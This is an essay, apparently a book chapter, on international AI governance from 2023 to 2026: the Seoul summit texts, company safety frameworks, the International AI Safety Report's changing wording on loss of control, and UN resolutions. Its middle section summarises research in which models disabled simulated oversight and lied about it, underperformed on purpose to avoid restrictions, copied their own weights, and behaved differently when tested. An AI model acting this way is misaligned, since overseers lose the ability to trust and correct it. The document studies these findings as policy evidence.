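Britain and South Korea hosted the next AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. By then some governments employed their own evaluators, so officials preparing for the summit could get precise technical terms from colleagues. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023 and Japan set up in February 2024. The institutes test models for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but have no power to regulate. Some analysts worry that they are too close to the companies whose models they test.

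The summit produced three main texts, which news reports often ran together.

| Text | Who endorsed it | What it contains on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' declaration, 21 May | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU | A "broad range of risks", without examples |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | US: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics. United Arab Emirates: G42 and Technology Innovation Institute. Canada: Cohere. France: Mistral AI. China: Zhipu.ai | A promise by each company to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk |
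| Ministerial statement, 22 May | The ten countries above and the EU, with Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight, and a plan to identify thresholds |

China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but endorsed neither government text at Seoul, though its officials attended the ministers' meetings (MLex, 2024). A Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, did sign the company commitments.

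The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both government texts. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and said almost nothing about what might go wrong with AI systems. They "welcome" several other documents but only "note" the company commitments. Diplomats take that difference seriously, as the quarrel over the climate panel's 2018 report showed.

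The ministers were far more precise the next day. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, had used "autonomous replication and adaptation" to mean a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself and adjust to obstacles.

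The word "propensity" matters as much as the list. A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do, so a model might be able to deceive its supervisors but hardly ever try. By including propensity, the ministers allowed that a system might be disposed to escape control, which people who see AI as a tool deny. Governments had removed much the same idea from the Bletchley draft, in the statement that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence". The Seoul wording is easier to use because an evaluator can test whether a model disables a safeguard or lies about what it has done, but can't easily test whether it seeks influence.

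The ministers asked for "further empirical data" about highly agentic systems, but not about weapons. They did not mention that many researchers thought loss of control very unlikely, and they only noted the interim scientific report that Bengio's group had published a few days earlier. They also left cyberattacks out of their examples of severe risk, although the G7 and the Bletchley governments had included them.

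The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable". If they could not bring the risk below a threshold, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". This was the closest the laboratories had come to meeting the pause letter's demand of March 2023, but each company would decide for itself when to stop. Anthropic had already adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, so the governments were spreading a laboratory's existing practice.

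One paragraph of the Seoul commitments also restates the White House pledges, from red-teaming to "the world's greatest challenges". The American text of July 2023 is therefore a source for both the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. But the companies did not repeat the risk list. Their text does not mention weapons, hacking or self-replication, and it leaves each company to give examples of intolerable risk.

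### Why governments accepted specific words

The G7 could probably agree on more than a larger, more varied group because its members are few and similar, but they still disagreed about regulation. The EU was writing a law while Japan and the United States preferred a lighter approach, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. A voluntary code suited both sides, especially as the G7 added that jurisdictions could take "their own unique approaches" to implementing it.

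At Seoul, ten countries and the EU issued the vaguest text, while 27 countries and the EU issued the most specific one, so the size of the group does not explain the difference. The 27 were not especially like-minded either, as they included India, Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and the United States. All but Mexico and New Zealand had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but were missing from the ministers' list at Seoul. China's absence may have made agreement easier, since one determined government can keep a sentence out of a text, but there is no public evidence that China objected to this sentence.

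The ministers' choice of verbs probably mattered more. They "recognize" that severe risks "could be posed" and say that assessing them "may involve" measuring capabilities. A government that thinks self-replicating AI is a fantasy could accept such wording without conceding much. Companies would do the testing, which several had already agreed to, and no government had to say how much replication or deception would be too much. The leaders' text may have been blander because leaders have to explain their texts to voters, while technology ministers write partly for specialists.

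### Whether the words committed anyone

Naming a specific risk without agreeing on a threshold arguably commits nobody. A company can test a model for deception, find some, publish the result and release the model anyway. The frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul largely support this view. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

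The scores were especially poor on thresholds. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". For loss of control, they typically described open research directions instead of safeguards. Some companies weakened their promises in later versions without a clear justification. Sixteen companies signed at Seoul, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later, but only twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025.

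Aviation has had decades to develop its standards, so the low scores partly reflect a young field. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so immature science cannot fully explain the low scores.

Since then, lawmakers have given the frameworks some legal force. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Lawmakers might have done this without the Seoul summit, since Anthropic's policy was already public, but the summit made such documents normal across the industry.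 The objection therefore holds better for May 2024 than for later years, but it still applies, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a good reason to write a vague one.

### What became of the promised thresholds

The ministers said they planned to identify thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France in February 2025, but they did not promise to agree on any. Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, presented this ambition as a settled intention. The term "red lines" also changed the meaning, because AI policy researchers use it for capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, while the ministers meant the point at which a risk would be severe without safeguards.

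The ministers wanted to identify when a risk becomes severe, while the companies had promised to decide when a severe risk becomes intolerable. Companies therefore could not simply have adopted the ministers' thresholds, even if the ministers had identified them.

The OECD took up the question of thresholds. For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements in autumn 2024 from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They disagreed most with letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43), which is roughly what the Seoul commitments allow. Leaving it to governments alone scored −0.42. They agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (+1.56), and nearly as many respondents agreed that conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set.

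The experts agreed much less about what the thresholds should be. They were most divided on whether to define some thresholds by the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Company respondents tended to oppose using computing power to select models for further scrutiny, while others tended to favour it. Almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their survey did not directly ask whether thresholds were a good idea.

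On 7 February 2025, just before the French summit, the OECD and the British institute held a two-hour session near Paris. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* linked the session to the ministers' ambition. Speakers included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the OECD's nuclear agency. American aviation regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Participants said this model would be hard to apply to frontier AI because the technology is new, changes constantly, has many uses and has left few records of past accidents. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began discussing thresholds.

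The session ended without a proposed threshold. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* instead lists open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. The summit's statement did not mention thresholds. Schuett and colleagues published their results six months after the ministers' deadline.

Participants at the session recognised that setting a threshold also requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so better measurement alone would not have been enough. The Montreal negotiators also had no percentage from their scientists, but they negotiated one and agreed to review it. The Seoul ministers set themselves a deadline for proposals but did not agree on a procedure for choosing a number.

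## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

Officials wrote the texts that governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul, but the Bletchley governments also commissioned an assessment from scientists, the International AI Safety Report. Its three main editions each describe expert opinion on loss of control in slightly different words, and none needed government approval.

### How scientists write the report

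The UK government appointed Yoshua Bengio as chair and published the report's rules in February 2024. Its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair the final say on the report's scope and wording. Bengio also chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers. The countries invited to Bletchley, the EU, the UN and, since the first full edition, the OECD nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts. Governments only nominate advisers, whereas at the IPCC they approve the summary line by line. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio works, provide a secretariat that collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.

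The UK government said the IPCC's practices had helped inspire the report's rules. Writers must state clearly where experts agree, and must acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". If panel members cannot agree on the text, Bengio decides, and those who still object can add their views in a footnote or an appendix. The IPCC publishes its drafts and comments, but the report's rules don't require the secretariat to do so. Outsiders can compare the finished editions but can't see who asked for a change.

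Some panel members work for governments or companies. In the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the American member was an official at the Department of Commerce, the British member was a departmental scientific adviser, and the Japanese member worked for Sony. China's member was Yi Zeng, who had signed both open letters of 2023.

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out a few days before the Seoul summit, with contributions from 75 experts. The full edition of January 2025 had 96 contributors. Two short updates followed that autumn, because the writers thought the field was moving too quickly for an annual report. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 with more than 100 contributors and a panel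 nominated by 29 countries. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, had a panel member for the two earlier editions but is not among the 29, although many American academics still wrote or advised.

### How the wording on loss of control changed

The table leaves out the second update, of November 2025, which dealt with safeguards.

| Edition | How likely experts think loss of control is | Current systems | Main new evidence |
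|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | "implausible", "likely" or "low-likelihood" | The risk "appears negligible" | Mathematical models and a few cases of AI systems misleading people |
| First full edition, January 2025 | "implausible", "likely to occur" or "modest-likelihood" | "not capable of undermining human control" | Tests of OpenAI's model o1 |
| First update, October 2025 | Not covered in the section on control | Some behaviour "potentially raises the risk" | Laboratory studies of models that recognise tests |
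| Second full edition, February 2026 | "implausible" or "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" | "early signs of relevant capabilities" | Models that disabled simulated oversight, hid abilities or exploited loopholes in tests |

The change from "low" to "modest" between the first two editions is hard to interpret because the report defined neither word. The main new evidence came from tests of o1 that OpenAI ran or paid for before release. One outside organisation reported that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. This result is evidence of what a system can do, but "low" and "modest" describe what a group of experts believes, and the report cited no survey showing that anyone in that group had become more worried.

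The January 2025 edition explained more fully why experts disagree. It separated the question of whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control from the question of whether they would use that ability. On the second question, it described evidence on both sides. In one study, people with little time rated a system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, with invented quotations. But human feedback had also made AI systems less likely to produce other unwanted output, such as offensive remarks. Some mathematical models suggest that a capable system with the wrong goals would usually resist oversight, because an overseer might stop it from achieving those goals. The edition warned that some of these models wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training.

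They also predicted that AI was unlikely to become capable enough for loss of control within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out. Conditional predictions of this kind had helped the Montreal negotiators.

In one passage, the January 2025 edition claims more than its evidence supports. The interim edition had cited the 2023 extinction statement and correctly noted that the signatories did not explicitly refer to loss of control. Eight months later, the January edition said that loss of control was "among the concerns" that had led several hundred researchers and developers to sign. This was a small amplification, made without any diplomat's involvement. Some signatories certainly had loss of control in mind, but the statement does not specify what would cause extinction, so it can't show why people signed.

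In October 2025, the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) reported that some models could tell when they were being tested and behaved differently as a result. For example, a model might deliberately do badly so that testers underestimated its abilities. The update stressed that there were few such studies, that most took place in laboratories, and that their relevance to real use was very uncertain. But its section on control, like the Bletchley Declaration, does not describe how experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI.

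The second update, in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered methods for preventing misuse and failures. It found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. It also described research on keeping increasingly autonomous systems under human control, but said that the evidence on whether such safeguards work in practice still had important gaps.

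### Two camps instead of three

Much more experimental evidence was available by February 2026. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Other models scored unusually badly on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their release. In at least one experiment, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

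The report contrasted this with evidence that current systems were still far from escaping control. Models usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. The report considered only evidence published before December 2025, so it could not assess the escapes from test environments that Bengio and Yann LeCun later interpreted so differently. It also said that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The task length METR measured for the best model that spring was several times longer.

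Despite the additional evidence, the 2026 edition gives less information about the range of expert opinion. The interim and 2025 editions separated experts who thought loss of control likely from those who thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition combines them into one group who consider it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it could be so severe. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% both belong in that group, just as all five invented experts in the first section could sign a sentence about "potential" harm.

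The new sentence is accurate, and the old categories had no numbers either. The 2026 report also explains the disagreement better, attributing it to different views about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. A stricter definition may also explain some of the change. In the interim edition, loss of control meant that society could no longer "meaningfully constrain" some AI agents. In 2026 it meant that regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible", which should be less likely. But readers still cannot tell from any of these sections whether most experts think the risk is tiny or substantial.

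### The Irish dissent

One panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, recorded his disagreement with the interim edition in two notes on a page headed "Differing views", between the chair's closing note and the glossary. In the first, he objected that the tone was "excessively negative". He thought the wording could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever people did, which might make policymakers less likely to act on the report. In the second, he asked future writers to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and ways of regulating them. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a "significant omission".

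Seoighe therefore disagreed about tone and about which problems to cover, and did not dispute a finding about loss of control. The writers could not settle disagreements over tone or coverage with better data. He may also have been passing on other people's concerns, since Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) reports that he described his role on the 2025 edition as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts.

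The next edition seems to partly answer Seoighe's first note. It says that AI usually helps people and organisations to be more effective, and its key findings include the statement that "choices made by people determine its future". The interim edition had already included a similar remark, so this may not have been a response to him. His request for wider coverage had less effect. The 2025 table of contents has no section on human rights assessments, and the 2026 edition has a narrower scope still, although it adds sections on human autonomy and on how society can prepare for shocks from AI.

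Neither of the later editions lists a section of differing views in its table of contents. This does not prove that everyone agreed, because panel members can also record objections in footnotes, and a member may have decided that an objection printed at the back of a long report was not worth making.

### What reached ministers and journalists

The 2026 edition has an executive summary for readers who will not read the full text, and forewords by ministers from Britain and India. The news agency AAP also distributed the statement by the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose government hosted the next AI summit that month. The table shows how each text, from the full report to Vaishnaw's statement, treats loss of control.

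| Text | Wording on loss of control | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full section | Expert opinion "varies greatly"; current systems show "early signs" of the necessary abilities, mainly in laboratories | |
| Executive summary | Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but are improving and increasingly recognise tests | Disagreement among experts and the role of laboratory evidence lost; reassurance slightly strengthened |
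| Indian minister's statement | Practical measures can "reduce high-impact failures" | Loss of control itself lost |

The executive summary omits the disagreement, probably to save space, since each risk gets only a few lines. But the January 2025 executive summary included all three views, so the omission is a choice. It affects the readers who are least likely to look up the full section. It is also hard to reconcile with the rule that the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, unless doing so later in the report is enough.

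Ministers' forewords to the report became vaguer while the evidence was becoming more detailed. In the interim edition, South Korea's science minister wrote of "the possibility of autonomous systems exceeding human control", and in January 2025 the British and French ministers acknowledged that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading. In 2026 the British minister did not name any particular risk. A foreword, however, is a place to welcome a report rather than to summarise it.

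Other texts exaggerated governments' support for the report. The UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* described the interim edition as research "supported by over 30 nations". Exactly 30 had nominated panel members, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) described the report as "backed by" a panel whose members gave technical feedback. "Supported" and "backed" are vague enough to be defensible, but a reader could easily take them to mean that governments had endorsed the findings.

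The 2026 International AI Safety Report said that technical safeguards were "improving but still show significant limitations", and that some incidents would probably occur despite them. The headline of heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026* was stronger, stating that existing AI safety practices "are insufficient". A reader of the report could reasonably conclude this, but whether a safeguard is sufficient depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, which the report deliberately left to governments.

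### Bengio's influence

Bengio's control over the wording as chair matters more because he has warned so publicly about AI, in the open letters of 2023 and later at the Security Council. The latest edition also includes, among promising research, AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, works on this idea. The front of the report lists his affiliation with LawZero, but readers would have to know what LawZero does to see the connection.

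Bengio has included people who disagree with him among the report's writers and senior advisers. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, he said that the 26 senior advisers to the interim edition had "a wide diversity of views". They included Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology, and Thomas Dietterich, who objects to surveys about extinction. All three also advised on the later editions, and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor joined the writers in 2025. LeCun, the best-known person who dismisses the risk altogether, has not been a writer or senior adviser.

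The text is the best evidence that Bengio has not imposed his views. In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report called loss of control a set of "hypothetical future scenarios", which is much milder than his speeches. When OpenAI announced striking results for its model o3 after the writing had finished, he discussed them in a separate chair's note. He wrote that o3 had passed a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought out of reach, and told readers to bear this in mind when reading the risk assessments.

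### Which risks and which remedies

All editions cover only general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of tasks. They leave out narrower systems, such as those built only to score job applicants or benefit claims. Critics of the Bletchley Declaration had complained that such systems were already harming people. In his note to the interim edition, Bengio defended the restriction but admitted that any group of AI systems is hard to define cleanly.

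The 2026 report covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier and drops the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It explains that rigorous analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that the new UN scientific panel, in which Bengio also has a role, would consider AI's broader effects. This is a sensible division of labour if the UN panel does that work well. The report also justifies its narrower scope by quoting the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier. The British hosts had chosen that focus partly because of warnings from researchers, including Bengio, so experts were now justifying what they studied with government language that experts had helped to shape.

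*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that the January 2025 report concentrated on technical ways to reduce risk, and points out that a reliable system is not necessarily a safe one. A model can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause harm if someone misuses it. The 2026 report partly addresses this objection in its section on loss of control, which covers how critical the systems around an AI agent are, what resources the agent can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that can create new accounts on a cloud computing service has more opportunity to copy itself than a customer service chatbot, even if the same model runs both.

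### Numbers and company evidence

None of the three main sections on loss of control includes a probability, a definition of "low" or "modest", or the share of experts who hold each view. The interim edition argued that there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood and that scientists' opinions "cannot replace" research. These are good reasons not to present a single figure as a finding, but weaker reasons to leave out how widely researchers' estimates vary in surveys such as the one by Grace and colleagues, because opinions can be reported without treating them as measurements of the risk.

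Elsewhere the report has used calibrated language. The October 2025 update repeated a British cyber security agency's forecast that AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective by 2027, and gave the agency's range for that phrase, 95–100%. The 2026 edition added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. These forecasts and scenarios concern what AI will be able to do rather than how likely people are to lose control of it.

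Evidence from AI companies is a problem partly because companies have the best access to their own models. The October update puts an asterisk on any source that an AI company published, and on any preprint with at least half its authors at one. In the section on monitoring and control, 6 of the 12 sources have an asterisk. The January 2025 edition warned that "economic incentives may bias" what companies find out about their own systems, and called for more evidence from independent evaluators. The direction of the bias is not obvious, because a company might play down a dangerous ability to protect sales or publicise one to make its model look powerful.

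Bengio excluded companies from commenting on the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, then asked them for evidence for the next one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts of both full editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second. Reviewing drafts gives companies a chance to influence the text, but the writers decide which comments to accept. Excluding companies would not have removed their influence, because the writers would still have needed to cite the companies' tests.

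### Authority without government approval

Governments can easily ignore a report they have not approved. The Seoul ministers only noted the interim edition, and the Paris summit's statement did not mention the full edition, published two weeks earlier. The panel was supposed to help. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, its members "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. The report also has no permanent institution behind it. The UK government (2025) promised to provide the secretariat only until countries agreed on a long-term international home.

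Supporters of the arrangement can point to how quickly it has produced results. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought that the report had "accomplished a great deal in a short time", and described a shared, science-based picture of a problem as an important first step towards collective action. The interim edition took about six months, far less time than an IPCC assessment takes. The later updates let the writers respond to new evidence within a year, which would have been almost impossible with line-by-line approval.

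An Oxford proposal for the UN panel, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would let an advisory council change a report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed to each amendment. This compromise is meant to win political support without giving any member a veto. A council with this power might have made the International AI Safety Report harder to ignore. It could also have voted to remove the statement that some experts think loss of control is likely, a statement the writers themselves dropped in 2026.

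## The United Nations from the first Security Council meeting on AI to the Global Digital Compact, 2023 to 2024

Three and a half months before the Bletchley summit, a researcher told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. By July 2024 the General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN members, had adopted two resolutions on AI, and neither mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control. Every country that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration is a UN member, so governments that had accepted the word "catastrophic" in November 2023 accepted resolutions that omitted it a few months later.

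### Two experts at the Security Council

Britain chaired the UN Security Council in July 2023 and convened its first meeting on AI on 18 July. The verbatim record is *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023). António Guterres, the Secretary-General, told members that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the IPCC, and said he was appointing advisers to study the options.

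Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was worried about misuse and unpredictability. He did not mention extinction, although the head of his company had signed the extinction statement seven weeks earlier. He said that a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons, and that developers were "building engines without understanding the science of combustion", so they might discover a fault only after release. He urged governments not to leave AI to a few companies and to invest in ways of testing it. At the time there were no standards for testing frontier systems, so governments had to rely on what companies told them.

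Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave a much starker warning, though he thought less of the technology. He described current AI systems as information-processing tools with no real understanding, which nobody should trust to make decisions. Yet he said, without giving probabilities, that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, it might exploit human weaknesses without knowing "what we mean by humans, death and life". In the long term, he said, people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding a solution might take decades. Zeng fits neither cluster in Field's survey, because he saw present AI as a tool and still feared it.

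### What governments repeated

Almost every government on the Council raised misuse, usually by terrorists, hackers or people spreading false information. Mozambique and Albania also repeated Clark's point that developers do not fully understand their own systems. China came closest to taking up his request for testing when it called for evaluation over a system's whole life cycle. Its ambassador also said AI must not run away "like a wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments".

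No government adopted Zeng's claim about extinction. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister went furthest, warning of "the potential for catastrophic outcomes" and saying that governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. A delegate could support this conditional proposal without deciding how likely the risk was. Ecuador's representative asked how people could ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". Albania's representative attributed fears for civilisation to "some, more alarmist" voices. The American and British speakers mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control, though most of the leading laboratories were in their countries.

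Several members doubted that the Council should discuss AI. Brazil thought it premature to treat a mostly civilian technology as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly, and Ghana also wanted to involve all UN members. Russia's representative said that experts would probably need years to establish what the risks were, and opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. He had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace. Its answer listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation, but also noted that AI could have a positive impact. He told the Council that the system agreed with him that the connection was "somewhat artificial".

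### The Secretary-General's advisers

Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence first met in October 2023. He chose its 38 members and a secretary after more than 1,800 nominations from 128 countries, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). James Manyika of Google was one of its two chairs. Other members from companies included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. The body also included Zeng and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter.

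The members served in a personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, September 2024), lists their names without their employers, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn that an executive of a leading AI developer co-chaired the body. The members called the report a "majority consensus" that none of them had to endorse in full. Its table of contents lists no section for differing views, whereas the International AI Safety Report includes a page with objections from Ireland's nominee.

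For two weeks in May 2024, the UN technology envoy's office surveyed AI experts for the advisers. It invited people from its own and the advisers' networks, then others whom respondents recommended. In all, 348 people from 68 countries replied. Almost exactly half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which covers western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The office's main question was how concerned respondents were that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. They rated fourteen kinds of harm from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned).

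| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Governments' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |

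Experts outside the Western group were more worried about loss of control than those within it, and the gap was one of the largest in the survey. The two groups barely differed on inequality. These results do not fit the common idea that rich countries worry about loss of control while everyone else worries about access, although both groups ranked inequality far above loss of control.

The survey cannot show what these experts thought about long-term catastrophe. Someone who expected people to lose control of AI in 2035 could truthfully have answered "not concerned" about the next 18 months. The list of harms did not include extinction, and the sample came from the UN's contacts. The advisers used the results mainly to argue that a group choosing which risks matter should represent all regions.

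### How the advisers handled extreme risks

The advisers thought that compiling a complete list of AI's risks for all time was "a fool's errand", and instead sorted risks by who or what was vulnerable, from individuals to the environment. They stated as fact, in their own name, that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution. Clark's claim thus reached a UN report largely intact, fourteen months after he made it.

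The advisers mentioned extinction near the end of the report, when they considered whether the world needs an international AI agency. They wrote that discussions of AI "often resolve into extremes". Some people they had consulted foresaw boundless opportunities, and others feared "division and unemployment, and even extinction". The advisers said that they did not know what would happen and had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science". They did not explain why experts disagreed about extinction or how many took it seriously. They also presented hope and fear as opposite extremes, which obscures the fact that many people hold both, including the laboratory heads who signed the extinction statement.

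The advisers did not recommend creating an agency yet, but they named developments that might justify one. These included signs of superintelligence, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems". They also warned that governments that waited for a threat to emerge might respond too late. Loss of control thus remained a condition for future action. The condition is hard to apply because Yoshua Bengio might have said that the prospect of uncontrollable systems already existed in 2024, while Yann LeCun might never accept that it does.

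To monitor AI, the advisers recommended an independent scientific panel that would publish an annual report and shorter reports on new risks. They named the IPCC as a precedent and praised it for giving researchers and policymakers a shared understanding. They did not propose the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which governments approve findings line by line.

### Two resolutions and one formula

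While the advisers were still at work, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as 78/265. The United States led the negotiations. China led the negotiations on the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), known as 78/311. "Capacity building" means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and money to develop and use AI themselves.

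| | 78/265, led by the United States | 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Main aim | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development | Capacity building in developing countries |
| Risks | Inequality, discrimination, false information, breaches of human rights and privacy, accidents, "threats from malicious actors" | "Potential risks and challenges" |
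| Testing | Encourages testing before release | Lists it only as a stage in a system's life cycle |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Catastrophic harm | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The United States and China supported each other's resolutions. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) counted China among the 123 countries that co-sponsored the American resolution. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that the Chinese resolution had more than 140 sponsors and that China's ambassador called the American one "more general". He thanked the United States for its positive role, then strongly criticised its plan to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

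The White House had already used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the title of the July 2023 company pledges, which included promises to test models for specific dangers such as self-copying. At the UN, governments defined the phrase by the broad list of qualities that Wasil and Durgin quote, none of which specifically requires that people be able to stop a system. The American resolution does promote human oversight, but its examples are reviews of automated decisions and redress for the people affected. Those measures would help someone wrongly refused a loan by an automated system, but would do little about an AI agent that had copied itself to another server.

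By July the definition had become agreed language, and governments reused most of it in the Chinese-led text, leaving out "privacy preserving", "sustainable development oriented" and "responsible". They also copied the opening of the American passage on risk almost word for word, including its reference to the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI, but removed the list of harms that followed. They changed the statement that such conduct would "pose risks" to say that it "could pose potential risks and challenges", which hedges the claim twice. These changes involve both softening and omission, though a resolution about training and equipment has less need for a list of dangers.

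General Assembly resolution 78/265 reflected Clark's request for testing more than Zeng's warning. In it, governments encouraged the "identification, classification, evaluation, testing, prevention and mitigation" of risks before anyone releases a system. They did not specify what to test for, and they asked for measures that would also "promote innovation".

The word "existential" appeared in the debate but not in the resolution. According to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that AI posed "existential, universal challenges". Her example was the damage that deepfakes could do to political debate. Zeng had used the same word the previous July with a very different meaning.

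### No military AI

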